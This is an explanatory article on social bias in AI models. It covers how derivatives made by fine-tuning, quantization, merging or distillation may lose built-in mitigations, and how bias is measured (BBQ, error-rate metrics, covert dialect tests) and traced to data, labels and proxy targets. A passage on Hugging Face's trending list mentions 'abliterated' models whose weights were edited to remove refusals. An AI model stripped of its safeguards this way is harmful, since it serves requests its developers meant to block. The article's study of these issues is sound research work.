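# Bias in trained AI models, and whether built-in mitigations survive when others modify the model

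## What bias in a model is, and how one model becomes many

A machine-learning model has social bias when it systematically treats or portrays people differently according to group, such as gender, race, religion, dialect or class. Models learn this bias from the text and images they are trained on, the labels people attach to that data, and the objectives developers set in training. Many developers try to remove it before release by changing the model's data, training or weights. These changes are called built-in mitigations, as opposed to filters or rules that someone adds around the finished model.

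After a developer releases a model, other people often retrain it, compress it, combine it with other models or add instructions to it. The released model is called the base model, and the result is a derivative. The base model's developer is upstream, and the people who build on the model are downstream. A derivative may keep the base model's mitigation, lose it or acquire a new bias, and the upstream developer will usually never see the derivative.

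### Decisions, portrayals and values

A biased model can harm people when its outputs inform decisions about them. Suppose a bank's model rejects creditworthy loan applicants from one group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. The rejected applicants lose a loan, and in principle someone could count them. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) lists university admissions, predictions of reoffending and insurance rates alongside loans as areas where automated decision-making has spread.

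A model can also cause harm through how it portrays people, even when it makes no decision about them. A chat model that makes every nurse a woman and every doctor a man whenever a user asks for a hospital story repeats a stereotype to a very large number of readers. A model might write stereotyped stories and still score job applications evenly, or the other way round, so developers need to measure the two kinds of harm separately.

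What counts as bias is partly a value judgement. Lechner and colleagues ask whether a model that places the word "woman" closer to "nurse" than to "doctor" is itself biased or faithfully reflects a bias in society. They leave the question open, and engineering cannot settle it.

When a model makes decisions, whether it counts as biased depends on the standard of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the employer's requirements. A tool that makes no mistakes shortlists those 60 men and 40 women. People who judge fairness by error rates will call the tool fair, but people who want equal shares of men and women on the shortlist will call it biased. To make the shares equal on a list of the same length, the employer would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. Lechner and colleagues mostly use standards that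 treat a correct decision as fair, but they say that the choice of standard depends on societal goals and may vary from task to task. Someone who thinks the requirements themselves reward unequal schooling has a reason to choose a different standard. A developer's claim that a model is "debiased" is therefore vague unless they say which groups and which standard they mean.

### Weights, training and access

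A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets their values. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes them as values the model has learned to achieve an objective its developers specified. No single weight represents gender or race, and a mitigation applied through training generally changes a great many weights slightly.

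Training usually sets a large language model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a dataset of trillions of fragments, and in doing so it learns grammar, facts and the writers' prejudices. In post-training, developers use much smaller, curated datasets to turn the model into an assistant. They may begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example inputs paired with good outputs. They often then train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, so that it becomes more likely to give the better one. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on these pairs, while the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score the answers.

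Developers can add a mitigation at either stage, and how much they do varies considerably. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) compared mitigation in four popular open models. Alibaba post-trained Qwen2.5 on data it had curated partly to reduce bias. Meta filtered unsafe content out of Llama 3's pretraining data and then tuned the model for safety in two steps. The French company Mistral described its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model as having no moderation mechanism. It's worth checking that the original model had a mitigation before asking whether a derivative keeps it.

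Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. When others apply supervised fine-tuning to a model, they perform technically the same operation that the original developer performed in post-training, but they choose the data and the aims. The basic reason to doubt that a mitigation will last is that further training can remove whatever earlier training put into the weights.

What a downstream developer can do with a model depends on how it is released. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or a programming interface. These companies can monitor what customers do and cut them off. Some also sell fine-tuning through the same interface, but the modified model stays on the company's servers.

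Other companies publish their models' weights for download, which means giving up control of the models and the ability to see how they are used. NTIA points out that a hosting site can take the file down, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server from which to withdraw the file. If a developer discovers a year later that the mitigation in a downloadable model was faulty, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it.

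### How people make derivatives

The simplest kind of derivative is made by prompting, which changes none of the model's weights. A developer writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the system places them before each user's message. This can turn a general chat model into a travel agent or a screening assistant, whether or not the weights are public. Prompting leaves the built-in mitigation intact, but the mitigation may no longer govern the answers, because the model now responds to text that the model's original developer never tested.

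Full fine-tuning sits at the other extreme, since it can move every weight in the model. For a model with many billions of weights this takes more computing power than most organisations have, which explains the popularity of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Here the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added or selected ones. The most common method by far is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights of a model sit in large tables, or matrices. Where the original model uses a matrix W, the LoRA version uses

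W + s·BA

in which B and A are two thin matrices that the developer trains, and s is a scaling factor that sets how strongly the correction counts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Other parameter-efficient methods train even fewer parameters. IA³ learns three sets of multipliers that turn some of the model's internal signals up or down. Prompt-tuning and the related P-tuning learn artificial input, made of numbers instead of words, that the model uses alongside the user's text. All of these methods leave the original weights unchanged in the file, but the mitigation may still not survive, because the output depends on the original weights and the additions together, and a small addition can cancel a small correction.

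Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and roughly 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The weights have to be rounded, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values. People who quantize a model generally want its behaviour not to change at all, so any change in bias is an accident. Pruning, which deletes weights that seem to matter little, carries a similar risk.

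Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Like quantization, it needs no new data. One of the original models can have a mitigation that another lacks.

Distillation differs from all of these because no weights need to pass from the old model to the new one. A developer collects the outputs of a teacher model and trains a student model on them. A mitigation can reach the student only to the extent that it shows up in those outputs, and the student may bring biases from its own earlier training. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training a small Qwen model on outputs of its own much larger R1, so the student inherits from two companies' models. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of families of open models, includes nine models that other developers trained from this student.

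### How many derivatives there are

Most public derivatives are on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. For their study of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, Taraghi and colleagues retrieved descriptive data on 834,963 models there. Of these, 50,465 were labeled as using parameter-efficient fine-tuning and had the configuration file that such a model needs to run. The file was valid for 49,982 models. Of those, 48,007 (about 96%) used LoRA. Qwen was the most common starting point, with 13,421 models, followed by Llama with 6,679 and Google's Gemma with 5,661. These are minimum counts, because Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to fill in a standard description and many leave fields blank.

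The site has grown a great deal since. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026, and Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 that autumn. A large share of these are built on a few popular families. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. Its summer report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gave 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. By December the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey.

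The exact totals are uncertain because they depend on what counts as a derivative. In March, a looser count that included every model tagged "Qwen" gave over 200,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Alibaba also runs its own distribution site, and outsiders can't count the copies that firms have modified and kept on their own servers. Those private copies probably include many of the tools that make decisions about people.

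Derivatives can themselves be modified. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 7% of downloads from the site went to models that had been modified two or more times. Information about a model tends to get lost as it is modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees among 1.86 million models, reports that descriptions grow shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. It also found a drift from multilingual models towards English-only ones. Someone who uses a model two modifications removed from the base model may have no way of knowing what mitigation the original had, or in which languages anyone tested it.

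Very few of these models will ever get an independent audit. Wu and colleagues excluded recent uploads and small files, and 93% of the 967,002 models that remained had fewer than two "likes". By Hugging Face's figures, the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. This concentration is a reason to build mitigations into base models, since work on a few of them could reach a large share of users if the mitigations survive later changes to the models.

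However, the most popular copy of a model isn't always the one the original developer tested. On the autumn snapshot of Hugging Face's trending list, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 has 117,000 downloads, while a quantized version by a separate group has 1.38 million. Four of the 30 models on that page have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" is slang for a model whose weights have been edited so that it stops refusing requests. The makers of these four models set out to remove refusals, but it isn't clear from the names whether they also removed the effects of any training against stereotypes.

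### Three kinds of downstream developer

What it means for a mitigation to survive depends on why someone modifies the model. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of developer. A malicious developer wants a biased result. An accuracy-driven developer wants the fewest errors and ignores fairness. A fairness-driven developer wants a fair and reasonably accurate result.

Their formal definitions cover a slightly different situation, in which an upstream party transforms the data and the downstream developer sees only the transformed version, but the logic carries over well enough. To protect against a hostile developer, every classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) that anyone could build on the transformed data must be fair. For an accuracy-driven developer, only the classifiers with the lowest possible error must all be fair. For a fairness-driven developer, one fair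 classifier at or near the lowest error is enough.

Suppose a developer trains a language model to give a job application the same score when only the applicant's name changes, for example from a typically male name to a typically female one. The developer releases the model, and three firms each download it to build a hiring tool.

The hostile firm wants to keep women out. It fine-tunes the model on applications it has labelled itself, giving women lower marks, and then checks that the tool rejects them. Here, the mitigation has to withstand someone who is trying to defeat it. This firm also has more freedom than the hostile developer in the formal definition, because it holds the weights and the original applications and could add a rule that discards women's applications before they reach the model.

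The accuracy-driven firm does not intend to make the model biased. It fine-tunes the model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and keeps whichever version best predicts them. If its managers favoured men during those years, a model that favours men will predict their decisions better, so ordinary training will push the model that way. If the old decisions were even-handed, there may be no such push. In this case, whether the built-in mitigation survives depends on the firm's data and training method. An upstream developer can learn something about whether it will survive by fine-tuning the model on realistic data and measuring the resulting bias.

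The fairness-driven firm will test its tool for bias and correct what it finds. It needs a base model that can still be adapted into a fair and accurate tool, and a heavy-handed mitigation can make this harder. Suppose the upstream developer had made the model insensitive to everything that correlates with gender, including career breaks. If that mitigation survived intact, the model would barely respond to a two-year gap, making it harder for the firm to have the tool treat the gap charitably, as a probable period of childcare.

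The hostile case is the hardest test of a mitigation. A mitigation that held against every possible use would also hold for the accuracy-driven firm, but one that holds for that firm might not hold against a hostile one. When a researcher shows that deliberate fine-tuning can put a bias back into a model, the result is evidence against any promise about hostile firms. It doesn't show what will happen at a firm that fine-tunes the same model on its ordinary records.

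## Measuring bias before and after a model is changed

Checking whether a mitigation survived requires measuring bias the same way in the base model and the modified model, then comparing the results. The choice of measure matters because one measure can stay flat while another changes a lot.

### Selection rates and error rates

When a model makes yes-or-no decisions, the usual measures compare rates between groups. Write D = 1 when the model's decision is yes, Y = 1 when yes is the correct decision, and G for the person's group. Demographic parity requires the same share of yes decisions in each group:

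P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The vertical bar means "given that". Correct decisions don't appear in this formula at all. Equalized odds does take them into account:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0

For y = 1, this compares the groups' true positive rates, the share of people who get a yes among those who should get one. For y = 0, it compares their false positive rates, the share who get a yes among those who should get a no.

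The error-free shortlist of 60 men and 40 women satisfies equalized odds and fails demographic parity. Imperfect tools run into the same conflict. Suppose a tool accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their gender. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, it accepts 52% of the men and 38% of the women. The gap between the groups always equals

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in the share qualified)

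so a tool can meet both standards only if the groups are equally qualified or if the tool accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

Real models rarely meet either standard exactly, so developers report how far off the models are. Two common measures are the true positive rate ratio, which divides one group's rate by the other's, and the false positive rate difference, which subtracts one from the other. For example, a model might read short biographies and name each person's occupation. If it recognises 78 of 100 male surgeons and 60 of 100 female surgeons, the ratio is 0.78 / 0.60 = 1.3, so it recognises male surgeons 1.3 times as often. If it also mislabels as surgeons 30 of 1,000 men and 10 of 1,000 women in other occupations, the false positive rate difference is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02.

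Each summary omits some information. A derivative that recognised 39 of 100 male surgeons and 30 of 100 female ones would also have a ratio of 1.3, although it misses far more surgeons of both genders. Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. With 100 surgeons of each gender, the 95% confidence interval around the base model's 1.3 runs from about 1.07 to 1.57, so a derivative that scores 1.2 may be no fairer. It is safer to publish the underlying rates and sample sizes along with any ratio.

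### BBQ and its bias score

*BBQ* (2021) introduced the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a widely used test of chat models' answers. Its hand-built questions target known stereotypes across nine social dimensions that matter in the English-speaking United States.

Each question has an ambiguous and a disambiguated form. For example, a question might describe a man and a woman who applied for the same engineering course, then ask which was bad at maths. In the ambiguous form the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated form adds that the man had failed algebra twice and the woman had won a prize for it, so the correct answer is "the man". If a model still picks the woman, a stereotype has outweighed the evidence. The benchmark also includes the reverse question, which here would be who was good at maths. This helps to distinguish a model with a stereotype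 from one that picks the woman every time.

For ambiguous questions, accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers. If S is the number of stereotyped answers and A the number of anti-stereotyped ones, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × S / (S + A) − 1)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the wrong answers lean neither way. *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on compliance risks in training, still uses this formula, multiplied by 100, but drops the first factor for disambiguated questions.

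Suppose a developer puts 100 ambiguous questions to a base model and to a derivative:

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 24 | 6 | 0.3 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.18 |
| Derivative | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.5 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.20 |

The score hardly changes, even though stereotyped answers rise from 24 to 35, because the formula simplifies to (S − A) divided by the number of questions. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version of the benchmark for India, writes it this way. The derivative gave 11 more stereotyped answers and 9 more anti-stereotyped ones, so the change in score reflects only the difference of 2.

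Anti-stereotyped answers don't make up for stereotyped ones, since in both cases the model has judged a person without evidence. Yet a model that never answered "unknown" and split its guesses evenly between the two would get a perfect BBQ score of 0. Readers therefore also need the model's accuracy, and preferably the counts of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers.

Taraghi and colleagues ran BBQ on 235 model variants that they had fine-tuned on conversations. They found that overall scores, averaged over the benchmark's nine categories, often hid losses in single categories. Sexual orientation and nationality were among the most sensitive.

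### Associations and decisions

All the measures so far are extrinsic, meaning they assess a model's decisions or answers on a task. Intrinsic measures assess the model's associations before anyone gives it a task. An intrinsic test might compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word after "The surgeon said that". Intrinsic tests appeal to upstream developers because they don't require knowing what the derivatives will do. However, they're only useful for this purpose if intrinsic bias predicts extrinsic bias.

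Most of the early evidence came from masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which intrinsic bias correlated poorly with bias after fine-tuning. One study, by Jin and colleagues, found that intrinsic bias did carry over. Delobelle and colleagues attributed the conflicting results to incompatible metrics. A test of how closely a model associates certain words may not measure the same thing as a count of its errors on a task, and the result can also depend on which template sentences and words the researchers choose.

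Mackraz and colleagues at Apple avoided this problem by using the same metric for a model's ordinary next-word probabilities and its answers to multiple-choice prompts. Their test sentences each contain two occupations and a pronoun that might refer to either. For each occupation, they took the absolute difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. In four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, the two sets of results had correlations of at least 0.94 across occupations.

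This fits the idea that mismatched metrics caused the earlier disagreement, but doesn't prove it. The earlier studies fine-tuned their models, while this experiment used prompting, which doesn't change a model's weights, so the experiment changed two things at once.

A high correlation also does not measure the amount of bias. In Llama 3 70B, the correlation between the intrinsic test and a plain multiple-choice prompt was 0.94, but the average difference was 22 percentage points on the first and 10 on the second. The occupations with the largest differences on one test tended to have the largest on the other, even though the sizes differed. A developer has to compare the size of the differences in both models before claiming that a derivative is no more biased than its base model.

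### Bias without naming the group

Two extrinsic tests can also disagree. A model may respond carefully when a question names a group but much less carefully when the text only hints at one. Researchers call bias in the first case overt and bias in the second covert or implicit. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a study by Bai and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias on BBQ but significant implicit bias in every category tested.

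The best-known evidence concerns dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and Standard American English. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am so happy". The model then had to complete a phrase such as "a person who says this tends to be". For each adjective x, the researchers could compare

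log [P(x | African American English text) / P(x | Standard American English text)]

averaged over many texts. A positive value means that the model links the adjective more strongly to African American English. None of the prompts mentioned race.

When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were all positive, such as "brilliant". When only the dialect differed, the adjectives most strongly associated with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers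 and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. These results show that the associations can carry over into decisions, but they don't predict outcomes in a real court, where there would be other evidence.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert adjectives did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The two models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. Still, a developer who tested only with questions that name the group would have reported a successful mitigation.

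The covert part of this finding has held up on newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using names and dialect as racial cues. In otherwise identical biographies, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 percentage points on average. When the cue was dialect, all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by 30 points on average. An audit that used only names would miss this dialect bias in every model. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for name-based bias, the form of hiring bias that auditors check most often.

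The size of the dialect gap is uncertain because it was measured on 15 pairs of short introductions that Törnberg constructed from a list of dialect features. Natural writing might contain fewer of these features and so produce a smaller gap, since Hofmann and colleagues had found that a higher density of them strengthens the stereotypes.

The 2024 finding about overt bias looks less secure. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of the limits of human-feedback training, found unfavourable overt associations with African Americans in every model it tested. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) described two writers to each of ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, either by showing a passage in dialect and its standard German equivalent or by stating that one person writes in a dialect such as Bavarian. All ten models were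 biased against the dialect writers in both cases, and the bias was stronger when the dialect was named than when it was shown. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about regional speech, though the experiment didn't test this.

Bui and colleagues also found that the models' associations did not match their decisions. German surveys show that people think of dialect speakers as friendly. The models linked dialect with unfriendliness when they assigned adjectives to the two writers, but followed the human stereotype when they made recommendations about them.

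The layout of a test can change the result. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, first one at a time and then next to a version with the same meaning in the other dialect. The gap between dialects was generally wider when the tweets were rated side by side, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size grew by 52%. Recruiters who use models to rank candidates are also comparing them with each other, so a test that scores one applicant at a time may understate the bias.

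The same team then tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score. In one-at-a-time ratings the effect size fell for half of the 12 traits. Side by side it fell for four and rose for eight. They also point out that an average can look small because large differences in opposite directions cancel out, so they report a second measure that averages the absolute difference within each pair:

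gap = (1/N) × Σ |score of standard version − score of dialect version|

A comparison between African American and Standard American English can't show whether a model is reacting to race or to the low prestige of a dialect. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study designed to separate these two effects. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. They had ten open-weight models judge the writers as tenants, neighbours and roommates, and found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

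The way a person speaks can also bias models. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which speakers from several countries read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models gave the Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than the American and British ones.

### When the evaluator is also a model

In large tests, another language model often scores the free-text answers. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, studied what happens when a mitigation targets one score and an independent evaluator uses another. Islam edited finished text and didn't retrain any model, so the study doesn't test built-in mitigations. But a developer who trains a model to do well on a bias score faces the same measurement problem.

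Islam used climate change messages that models had written for different audiences, in 660 pairs for men and women and 1,980 pairs for different age groups. The aim was to reduce differences in an index of persuasive style, which adds up scores for agency, certainty and commands. A simple rule-based word swap cut the average gap between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309. Two other models, Gemma and Olmo, rated how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3. In their ratings, the average difference increased by 0.05 and 0.06 after the swap. The age groups showed the same pattern.

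The two evaluators also often disagreed. They gave the same rating to 25% to 69% of the items, depending on the question, and Olmo's average ratings were higher by up to 0.78. Rewording the prompt changed the ratings by 0.04 to 0.27, while the main editing methods changed them by only 0.01 to 0.03. Anyone who scored a base model with one evaluator and its derivative with another could easily mistake the difference between evaluators for a change in bias.

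Comparisons within a single evaluator were more reliable. Islam tested a method that rewrote the message in each pair that scored lower on the index, and it reduced the gender and age differences in both evaluators' scores. But it's unclear whether human readers would notice the reduction. One person rated 160 of the pairs, and those ratings correlated only weakly to modestly with the models' (0.21 to 0.35).

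### A test to repeat on every derivative

The upstream developer should choose the metric and threshold and write them down before release, because it is too easy to find a measure afterwards on which the mitigation survived. For a chat model, the rule might be that no BBQ category can gain more than three stereotyped answers per 100 compared with the base model. A hiring tool needs a limit on the differences in error rates between groups, and at least one test in which only dialect or another indirect cue varies. If users will rank people side by side, the test should include side-by-side rankings.

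The developer should also keep the result for every item, along with the exact prompt, the settings and the evaluator's version. Item-level results are especially useful for quantized copies, in which many individual answers can flip while the totals stay the same. They also make the statistical comparison more precise. In the BBQ example, stereotyped answers rose from 24 to 35, but those totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If 15 questions changed to a stereotyped answer and 4 changed away from one, the derivative has probably become worse, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. If 35 changed to a stereotyped answer and 24 changed away from one, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time.

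Someone has to run the same test on every derivative, with the same evaluator and prompts, and rerun the base model each time in case the evaluator has changed. The upstream developer can do this for a few typical derivatives that it makes itself. For the rest, it has to publish the test and the base model's item-level results so that downstream developers can make the comparison. It should hold some questions back, because a downstream developer could fine-tune a model on the published ones, deliberately or by accident.

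## Finding where a bias entered the model

The remedy for a bias depends on where it came from, which a bias test doesn't show. For example, improving the training text won't fix a badly chosen prediction target.

### Who and what is in the data

Some groups appear less often than others in the text that models learn from. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a figure that Thaler, Köksal and colleagues cite in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024). They studied OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also published the model's entire pretraining dataset, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words were more common for only 28 occupations. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%.

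The researchers then had the model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter". The share of women in its texts correlated strongly with the share in the data but was slightly lower. The data already underrepresented women relative to the US workforce, so the model slightly widened an existing gap.

### Which words appear together

Equal numbers of men and women in the data wouldn't remove every bias, because models also learn which words tend to occur together. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test. They modelled it on a psychological test that infers people's biases from their reaction times. For a word w, a set A of male words and a set B of female words, the association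 is

s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

The test scores each word by subtracting its average similarity to a set of female words from its average similarity to a set of male words. If "physics" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.22 to the female words, its score is 0.08. The test then compares the average scores of two sets of words, such as science words and arts words, and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

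Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings trained on a corpus of 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019). They found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed this with larger word lists. The embeddings had learned the association from ordinary text, without anyone labelling names as pleasant or unpleasant.

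Recent work has found the same link in large language models. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair they measured how strongly the group word u and the describing word v go together in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

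PMI(u, v) = log [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

This value is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. The researchers subtracted the value for "diligent" from the value for "lazy", then checked whether the model preferred the stereotype more strongly for pairs with larger differences.

The correlation appeared after very little training. It was absent in an untrained model but consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards, where a step is one update of the weights. In the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, bias scores rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, around the time that general language skills began to level off. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns language, by absorbing which words go together, and their correlations fit this explanation but can't prove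 it.

### Labels made by people

Many models learn from examples that people have labelled, and they learn the labellers' mistakes too. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In the smaller collection, the probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

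They then trained a classifier on this collection. It flagged as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that the crowd workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), so an audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the problem. The 46.3% may also be too low, because it was calculated by treating the crowd workers' labels as correct. If a worker wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier flagged it too, that counted as a correct prediction.

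The correlation of 0.42 doesn't prove that the labels were biased. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database, which may have brought in different kinds of tweets in each dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. When workers had no information about dialect, they marked tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the dialect, and to 30.1% when the researchers asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so missing context explains at least part of the original labels. Some workers may also have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

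The problem extended beyond these two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

Biased labels can also affect models that were not trained on them. If a developer uses a toxicity classifier trained on such labels to filter a pretraining corpus, it will remove a disproportionate amount of harmless African American English. The language model will then have less of the dialect to learn from.

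### A target that stands in for the real aim

Sometimes developers can't measure what they want to predict, so they predict something related to it. The best-known case is a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analysed the tool's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

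The tool did not use race as an input. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, as a stand-in for medical need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects barriers to care such as lack of transport or childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

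A simplified example shows why leaving out race didn't help. Suppose a year's care costs $3,000 for each chronic condition, but every Black patient receives $1,800 less care in total. The hospital selects anyone with predicted costs above $11,000. A Black patient and a White patient each have four conditions, so the Black patient's care will cost $10,200 and the White patient's $12,000. If the model predicts these costs perfectly, the hospital will select only the White patient.

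If the model's only input is the number of conditions, it predicts the average cost for both of these patients. With 12% of patients Black, as in the hospital's data, this is $11,784, and the model selects both. So removing race can work if no other input reveals the gap in care. But the real tool also used the previous year's costs, procedures and medications. If the two patients cost $10,200 and $12,000 last year as well, the model can predict the same amounts again and reject the Black patient, even without race as an input.

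The developer could delete past costs too, but procedures and medications also reflect how much care a patient received. In any case, the better the model becomes at predicting costs, the more closely it reproduces the gap. The solution is to predict something else. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, all without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk:

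| Target | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less spending but more illness, which was closer to the programme's aim.

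The tool's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health and costs, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure. This worked because the records already contained a better measure of need. A firm that trains a hiring model on its managers' past ratings may have no better record of how well people did their jobs.

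### The training objective

Training can favour the majority even when the data and labels are accurate. Suppose a corpus refers to surgeons as "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30%. Pretraining minimises the average of −log P(next word), so with no other clues, the model does best by giving "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%.

The exaggeration begins when a system has to choose one word. If it always takes the most likely one, every surgeon becomes "he". Chat systems often choose at random instead, but first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "he" becomes

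0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

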